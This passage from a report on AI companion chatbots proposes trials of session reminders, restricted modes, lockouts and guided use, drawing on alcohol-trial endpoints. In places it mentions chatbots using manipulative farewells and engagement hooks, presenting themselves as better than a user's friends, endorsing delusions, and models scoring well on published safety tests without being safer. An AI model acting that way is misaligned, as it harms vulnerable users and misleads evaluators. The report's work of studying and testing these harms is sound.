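Market pressure might discourage the crudest tactics. In another of the experiments, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to quit the app and complain about it, especially when the companion sounded needy or coercive. A company that tracked such complaints might drop the arm-grabbing messages but keep the curiosity hooks, which keep people in the app longest.

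The company's incentives can also conflict with what users need. A lonely subscriber brings in money every month, so the company could try to keep them using the chatbot when they may need to use it less. A suicidal user brings a risk of being sued, so the company could have the chatbot refuse to talk to them when they may need it to continue the conversation for another ten minutes.

### Telling guidance from ordinary engagement

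*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) treats validation and reassurance as a concern only when they have certain effects, such as endorsing a harmful belief, discouraging the person from seeking help or increasing dependence. By that standard, comforting someone after a bad day is fine, but reassuring them about the same fear forty times a night may not be, even if every reply is kind.

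The difference should be visible in what the company does:

| Situation | Ordinary engagement | Guided continued use |
|---|---|---|
| Starting out | The user simply carries on | The user agrees a goal, limits and a date to review them |
| The user says goodbye | The chatbot asks another question | The chatbot says goodbye |
| The user mentions a friend | The chatbot offers itself as a better listener | The chatbot encourages the user to call the friend |
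| The user gets worse | Nothing changes | The plan becomes stricter or a person takes over |
| The user no longer needs the chatbot | The company tries to win them back | The company counts it as a success |

The fourth row matters most, because if the plan never changes when it fails, the user is just continuing without guidance. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that harm can build up without any single message looking unsafe, so a review should cover the user's sleep and relationships as well as the content of the chats. Ideally, a clinician or relative would take part, since a company that reviews its own plan has a financial reason to conclude that it is working.

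### Who should not be offered it

Guided continued use best suits emotionally dependent adults who are not in crisis and want to keep some of what the chatbot gives them. It may also suit people recovering from psychosis who have a clinician and someone at home to supervise. Without a supervisor, a limit of "brief supervised tasks" relies entirely on the person's promise to be brief.

Guided continued use is a poor choice during acute mania or psychosis, when a person may be unable to agree to a plan or keep to it. The treatment team should decide whether any use is safe, and a temporary ban will often be more sensible. Guided use is also unsuitable for anyone whose chatbot keeps endorsing their delusions after the company has tried to correct it, because a taper would only prolong the harm.

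When someone is in immediate danger of suicide, the chatbot should keep talking only to connect them with a person who can help, and should not present itself as the treatment. Kaveladze and colleagues limit their proposal to adults and older adolescents, and want stricter safeguards for younger children. Children who have never had an AI companion do not need a guided introduction to one.

Companies should also not offer guided continued use to people who have chosen to stop. Somebody who has locked themselves out for six months has chosen abstinence, and an email inviting them to try a gentler version would undermine that decision. If they want to return, they can ask for a plan once the lockout ends.

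## How to test each design

A session limit has failed if it cuts use without helping anyone. A company that introduces one can see within days whether people use its chatbot less, but finding out whether they are better off takes much longer.

### Why minutes of use are a poor measure

In the experiment with self-set phone limits, the limits cut use by 22 minutes a day. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports that participants' well-being rose by only 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. But participants did report fewer addictive habits, such as losing sleep or staying on their phones longer than they intended. The limits therefore seem to have helped in a way that measuring minutes alone would not show.

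Use can also fall for bad reasons. A suicidal person may stop confiding in a chatbot because it has started sending them helpline numbers, and a test that measures minutes of use would count this as a success. Use may also rise as someone's life improves, for example if they use the chatbot to practise for job interviews.

A better set of outcomes would cover the person's life as well as their use:

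| Outcome | How to measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Functioning | Questions about work, study, relationships and self-care | Changes slowly |
| Sleep | A wearable device or a short morning diary | Misses harm that happens by day |
| Human contact | Daily questions about people seen, and a loneliness scale | More contact isn't always better contact |
| Symptoms | Standard scales for depression, anxiety or psychosis | People with delusions may feel fine |
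| Crises | Health records of self-harm, emergency visits and admissions | Rare, so a trial has to be very large |
| Dependence | A questionnaire about distress and loss of control | Existing scales may not fit chatbots |

Researchers should choose one main outcome before the trial starts. If they test six independent outcomes at the usual 5% level, they have about a 26% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect even when the response has none. A company that could choose its main outcome afterwards could therefore often report an effect that was due to chance.

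Dependence scores shouldn't be the main outcome yet, because Milton and colleagues found that existing questionnaires poorly match people's own judgement. For delusions, a trial could track how certain people are of a belief. Morrin and colleagues suggest asking about this straight after a conversation, along with agitation and the urge to continue. A trial would still need to check that these early answers predict what happens later.

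### How alcohol trials came to accept drinking less

Alcohol researchers spent years solving a similar problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, stated in its draft guidance *Alcoholism* (2015) that the purpose of treatment is to improve the physical and social consequences of drinking. A trial that measured those consequences directly would have to be long and large, so the FDA accepted drinking as a surrogate endpoint, a measure that stands in for the benefit people care about.

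At that time it recommended defining success as either complete abstinence or no heavy drinking days, meaning no more than four US standard drinks in any day for men or three for women. A drug company could propose another definition if it had data linking that pattern of drinking to real benefits.

A group of researchers called the Alcohol Clinical Trials Initiative set out to supply the data. Their proposal used the World Health Organization's risk-drinking levels, which sort people by average daily consumption. The Alcohol Clinical Trials Initiative's *A Reduction in the World Health Organization (WHO) Risk Levels* (2018) gives the levels in grams of pure alcohol:

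| Risk level | Men, grams a day | Women, grams a day |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | More than 100 | More than 60 |
| High | 60–100 | 40–60 |
| Moderate | 40–60 | 20–40 |
| Low | 1–40 | 1–20 |

Abstinence is a fifth category, below low risk. A man who has eight US standard drinks a day (112 grams) is at very high risk. If he cuts down to four (56 grams), he drops two levels to moderate risk. Under the older definitions he might well have counted as a failure, because a single day with five drinks was enough to count as one.

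The researchers reported that people who dropped levels tended to have a lower risk of dependence, better mental health, healthier livers and lower medical costs. In April 2019 the FDA agreed to consider the measure. Its letter, *Request for Qualification Plan*, narrowed the proposal to two-level drops because these were more likely to matter to patients than one-level drops. The agency also wanted to assess the calendar-based interview that researchers use to count drinks. In February 2025, the FDA (2025) accepted a two-level drop as a main outcome in trials of medicines for adults with moderate to severe alcohol use disorder.

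This decision calls for some caution. Most of the supporting evidence shows that people who drank less were also doing better, but some of them may have drunk less because their lives had improved. The pharmaceutical industry also funded the initiative, and an easier target helps companies get drugs approved. However, *FDA endorses drinking reductions as valid clinical endpoint in Alcohol Use Disorder* (Carr, 2025) quotes one of the researchers as saying that all but one of the studies they reanalysed had public funding.

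Nobody has done the equivalent work for chatbots. There is no evidence that cutting use from three hours a day to one is comparable to dropping two risk levels, or that hours are the right unit. The first step would be to follow several thousand users for a year, recording both how they use chatbots and how they are doing. If late-night use predicted lost sleep and worse functioning but total hours did not, a trial could reasonably adopt late-night use as its surrogate.

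In alcohol trials, the FDA prefers to count how many people improved by a meaningful amount, because averages are hard to interpret. This approach is worth copying now in tests of chat assistants. An average fall of 20 minutes a day in chat time could mean that everybody cut down by 20 minutes, which may help no one, or that one person in six gave up a two-hour habit.

The FDA also recommended trials of at least six months. In one survey it cited, 62% of alcohol-dependent people had at some point gone three months or more without drinking, so a pause could easily look like a recovery in a short trial. The Alcohol Clinical Trials Initiative thinks three or four months may be enough with the new measure, since people's risk levels are fairly stable by then. Six months is the safer minimum for chatbot trials because nobody knows how long a change in chatbot use lasts.

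### Counting use that moves elsewhere

Suppose a daily cap cuts people's use of one chatbot from 120 minutes to 60, and the company reports a fall of 60 minutes. If those people spend 40 extra minutes on another chatbot, their total use has fallen by only 20 minutes, to 100. If each minute on the other chatbot is also one and a half times as harmful, the cap has not reduced the total harm.

In *Effects of restricting social media usage on wellbeing and performance*, Collis and Eggers (2022) randomly assigned half of a group of European university students to spend no more than ten minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat for a term. Software on the students' devices showed that the restricted students switched to messaging apps such as WhatsApp and spent no less time on their devices overall than the other students. Their well-being and academic results did not change significantly.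 A study that relied on Facebook's records would have missed the switch to WhatsApp.

Displacement can also outlast the restriction. Aridor (2022) cut off people's access to Instagram or YouTube on their phones. Those who lost YouTube spent more time on apps they had installed during the restriction, even after it ended. Similarly, a one-month lockout from a chatbot could lead someone to a less safe companion that they keep using for years.

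A trial therefore has to measure use across products, which is difficult. Zhao and colleagues blocked 36 AI services in participants' Chrome browsers and could detect ChatGPT conversations from any device, but they would probably have known that someone used a different chatbot on their phone only if that person told them. Collis and Eggers's software didn't work on iPhones, so they told students with iPhones to expect a request for a screenshot of their screen time. The best available approach is to combine device tracking with asking both the treatment and comparison groups directly about other chatbots.

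### A test for each response

The four responses need different tests because they work at different speeds and carry different risks. A reminder may affect the next hour and a lockout the next year. The designs below are proposals, and no company appears to have published a trial like any of them.

| Response | Comparison group | Main outcome | Likeliest harm | Follow-up | Pause the trial if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
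| Session limit (reminders) | The same people on nights without a reminder | Hours slept that night | Interrupting someone in distress | 8 weeks | Signs of crisis are more common after reminders |
| Mode restriction | Similar users who keep the function | Symptoms, such as depression | Grief at losing a companion | 6 months | Severe distress is more common with the restriction |
| Lockout | Users whose lockout starts later, and users locked out without a taper | Loneliness | A crisis, or a move to a less safe product | 12 months | Self-harm or emergency care rises after lockouts |
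| Guided continued use | Users who get the ordinary product and a list of local services | Functioning | Getting worse while proper treatment waits | 12 months | More people deteriorate with guidance than without |

All four trials should also record crises and the use of other products. An independent committee should apply the rules for pausing a trial, since the company has an interest in the result. The committee must set fairly strict thresholds in advance, because checking the data every week makes it more likely that an alarming difference will appear by chance. A single serious case still deserves immediate attention, whether or not the trial continues.

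### Reminders

Researchers can test reminders by randomising occasions instead of people. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) describes this method, in which software repeatedly decides at random whether to send each participant a prompt. Nahum-Shani, Dziak and Wetter (2022), in *MCMTC*, give the example of an app that asks people trying to quit smoking, four times a day, how strong their urge to smoke is. Unless the person is driving, a virtual coin toss then decides whether they get a suggestion, such as taking a walk. The researchers compare how often participants smoke in the next three hours with and without a suggestion.

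A chatbot company could do the same whenever a participant is still chatting at 11 p.m. It would show a reminder on a random half of those nights and compare how long the person slept on nights with and without one. The company could use the same data to check whether reminders work better at 11 p.m. than at 2 a.m., or stop working after the tenth one.

*Time2Stop* (2024) used a similar design with 71 young adults who scored high on a scale of smartphone addiction. For four weeks, each person got one of four kinds of pop-up each day, in a varied order, and had to type 12 digits to continue using an app. Pop-ups that adapted to users' feedback generally did better than those that didn't. But because every day of those four weeks had some kind of pop-up, the only way to test whether pop-ups were better than nothing was to compare them with a single earlier week without any. A chatbot trial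 should include nights without a reminder, spread throughout the trial.

These trials need few people because each person provides many comparisons. *Refocusing of Attention on Positive Events Using Monitoring-Based Feedback and Microinterventions*, a plan for a trial in people with chronic pain, calculates that 35 participants over 84 days would give an 80% chance of detecting a small effect of daily feedback.

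The method works only for effects that appear quickly and then fade. If Monday's reminder changes how someone uses the chatbot on Tuesday, the nights with and without reminders become harder to compare. The method also can't show whether two months of reminders leave people better off than two months without them. Testing that, or testing a daily cap, requires assigning different people to each condition.

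### Restricted modes

Each person should get one version of the companion and keep it throughout the trial, because switching its personality or memory on and off every day would cause the relational discontinuity the trial is supposed to measure.

The trial should randomise new and existing users separately, because only existing users have a companion to lose. The results for new users show the effect of the restricted mode alone, while those for existing users also include the effect of losing a companion. If the restriction helped new users and hurt existing ones, a trial that combined the two groups might find no effect.

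A company can also test two restrictions at once with a factorial design. It might divide 400 people into four groups of 100, one for each combination of memory (on or off) and manner (warm or cool). Researchers would compare the 200 people who have memory with the 200 who don't to find the effect of memory, then regroup the same 400 people by manner to find the effect of warmth. Testing each restriction in its own trial of 400 would take 800 people.

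Safety routing is harder to test, because it would be wrong to leave suicidal users with a model that the company knows handles suicide worse. But the company could route all of these users to the safer model and randomise which of them get an explanation for the switch. This would test Ni and Yang's suggestion that an explanation makes an interruption less hurtful.

### Lockouts

When a company has decided to lock out a whole class of users, it can't keep some of them as a permanent comparison group, but it can randomise when each person loses access. Suppose it randomly assigns users to three groups, whose lockouts begin in January, April and July. From January until July, it can compare people who have lost access with people who haven't. Because the assignment is random, a frightening news story in March should affect all the groups about equally. This gives much stronger evidence than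 comparing forum posts before and after a shutdown, which was the only option in the study of 19 disruptions.

Within each group, half could have a taper based on their own use, and the other half could stop all at once on the set day. Everyone will have lost access by July, so the trial can't compare a lockout with continued use over a full year. It can still compare people with and without a taper for as long as they keep answering questions.

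As with a taper, a delay is acceptable only if the product is safe enough to keep using. People who know they will be locked out in July may also start looking for another chatbot in May, which would make the comparison less reliable. Not warning them would avoid this but cause the sudden loss that did so much damage at Replika.

Keeping people in the study matters as much as assigning them fairly, because if the loneliest people in one group leave, the results will understate that group's loneliness. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Payment may partly explain the difference, since the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for staying off AI and the one-day group could earn $5.71.

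The analysis also has to include people who stop using chatbots. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed up 439 chatbot users, 108 of whom had stopped. When the researchers left those 108 out, two direct links between chatbot use and well-being became statistically significant, although the overall conclusions stayed the same. The main success of a lockout trial may be the people who leave chatbots for good, so excluding them would make little sense.

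A year of follow-up gives a chatbot study time to detect effects that develop slowly. Zhao and colleagues found that people who had taken the longer break felt more competent and more in control of their lives two weeks after it ended, though there had been no significant difference on its last day.

### Guided continued use

For guided continued use, the most useful question to test is what to do when it fails. Nahum-Shani and colleagues describe a design for this, the sequential multiple assignment randomised trial, again using smokers as the example. In it, 400 people are randomised to either an app or the app plus daily prompts. After two weeks, those still smoking are randomised again, to either a few online advice sessions or more frequent ones. Those who have stopped keep their original treatment.

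A chatbot version could start with 400 emotionally dependent adults who all have a plan to cut down. Half would follow the plan with the assistant alone, and half would also have a weekly call with a trained person. A third group, with the ordinary product and a list of services, would show whether guidance works at all. After six weeks, the researchers would identify everyone in the first two groups whose functioning had not improved. If that was half of them, the researchers would randomise those 200 people again. They would offer 100 of them more help with the same moderation goal and move the other 100 to a stricter limit, such as a daily cap that ends in a lockout.

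This would directly test when abstinence should replace a moderation goal, a decision the alcohol trials mostly left to patients and their doctors. It would also avoid forcing abstinence on people who were doing well without it.

The answer will depend on how the researchers define failure. Six weeks may be too early to judge failure in someone who is slowly rebuilding friendships, and far too late in someone who has stopped sleeping. Anyone who becomes suicidal or psychotic should leave the randomised plan and get clinical care the same day.

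### How many people a trial needs

The number of people depends mostly on how rare the outcome is. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, and accept a 5% chance of seeing an effect when there is none. If p₁ is the rate of an event in one group and p₂ the rate in the other, the number needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

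The next table applies this formula to invented event rates, for example the share of people who have a crisis during the trial.

| People in the trial | Rate without the response | Rate with it | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 0.15% | 0.075% | About 31,000 |
| All users | 0.15% | 0.12% | About 235,000 |
| Flagged users | 10% | 8% | About 3,200 |

In the first row, the response halves the number of crises, which is extremely optimistic. Even then, there would be only about 47 crises in one group and 23 in the other, so a few wrongly recorded cases could change the conclusion. In the second and third rows, the assumed fall is one-fifth. A trial that includes everyone needs over 70 times as many people to detect that fall as a trial of only flagged users.

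Recruiting flagged users is therefore the practical choice, even though many of the flags will be false. If 20% of them dropped out, as in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, each group would need to start with about 4,000 people to end with 3,200. But the result would apply only to the kind of people the software flags, so the trial would provide little evidence about people whose distress never shows in their messages.

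Academic researchers could hardly recruit 470,000 people for the trial in the second row. For OpenAI, this is about 0.04% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

### Is it ethical to withhold protection?

The main objection to these trials is that some at-risk users won't get the protection being tested. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much is known about whether the protection works. If a chatbot encourages self-harm, the company should fix it for all users immediately, and every group in every trial should have working crisis referrals. A trial can then compare responses when nobody knows which is better.

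Most of these responses are untested. Morrin and colleagues cite research suggesting that ending a conversation about suicide, which companies often do as a precaution, may itself be risky. Psychotherapy patients whose treatment ends early or against their wishes tend to do worse, and callers to crisis lines often improve during the call, so losing the connection can interrupt their recovery. Morrin and colleagues accept that this doesn't prove any chatbot rule harmful, and want supervised experiments that compare different ways of ending a conversation. A company that applies an untested rule to a billion people is also experimenting on them, but without learning from the result.

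The restriction can be the riskier choice for people with little other support. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Several had given up therapy because they could not afford it. One described a bot as their main way of talking through their feelings and wished they had a person instead. The researchers argue that apparent overreliance may reflect a lack of other care. We can't tell from a small group of volunteers how common this is, but a lockout trial would surely include some people like them. Its organizers should offer everyone who loses access a real person to talk to, at no charge.

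### Consent and access to company data

Companies routinely compare versions of a product without asking each user. That may be fine for the colour of a button, but a trial that could affect whether someone harms themselves needs that person's informed consent. Consent can be simple for reminders, because people can agree beforehand to get them on random nights, without knowing which.

Asking for consent makes the participants less typical. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users and ended up with 625. Consent can also change how people behave, since few would confide in a chatbot as usual if they knew that a researcher would read the conversation. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) dealt with this by asking for people's chat logs only at the final interview. This also lets people decide once they know what they have written, which seems fairer.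 But those with the most worrying conversations may be the most likely to refuse.

People who may become manic could consent while well, as with a self-binding directive, and name a relative or clinician who can withdraw them from the trial. Researchers normally need a parent's permission to include a child. This is awkward when a teenager has told a chatbot things their parents don't know, so before the trial starts, the researchers must explain to both the teenager and the parents what they would report and to whom.

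Even with consent, the evidence is split between institutions, because the chatbot company has the conversations and the hospital has the admission records. Morrin and colleagues propose that patients donate their transcripts and let researchers link them to health records of admissions, compulsory treatment, medication changes and self-harm. Names would be stored separately, and researchers would work in a secure system with only the data they needed.

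People may be fairly willing to share their usage data. In the follow-up survey by Zhao and colleagues, 326 of 442 people agreed to share records of how much they used ChatGPT, though these did not include their conversations. Researchers would still need the company's cooperation, because only the company can randomly assign users to get a reminder or a lockout. It would be sensible for the company to run the software and for an outside team to choose the main outcome in advance, collect the health data and publish the result whatever it is.

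The FDA generally wants two well-controlled trials before it accepts that a drug treats alcoholism, but a chatbot company can usually call a feature a safety measure without running any trials.

### What simulated users can and cannot show

A company can also have one AI play an at-risk user and another grade the chatbot's replies. Morrin and colleagues describe SIM-VAIL, which combines five kinds of vulnerability, such as mania or insecure attachment, with six things a user might want, such as agreement with a false belief. Each of the 30 scenarios runs for up to ten exchanges, and the software scores risk at every step. Such a test is cheap and repeatable, and a terrible answer to a suicidal user hurts nobody because the user is simulated.

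Simulations can show that one model endorses delusions more than another, and when in a conversation each model starts to. Longer simulations are better for this because they can detect changes that a test of single replies cannot. In a test OpenAI published in 2025, with conversations of up to 40 exchanges, the older version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies about suicide and self-harm as the conversation went on, while the newer version was more stable.

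Simulations can't measure the outcomes that matter most for a lockout or a taper, because a simulated user doesn't lose sleep, miss a companion or download a rival app. Published scenarios also become less useful over time, because a company that trains its models on them will score well even if its chatbot is no safer with real people.

Before a trial, companies should use simulations to reject versions that are too dangerous to try on anyone. For example, a company planning a taper for dependent users could simulate thousands of goodbyes and correct every reply in which the assistant pressures the user to stay.
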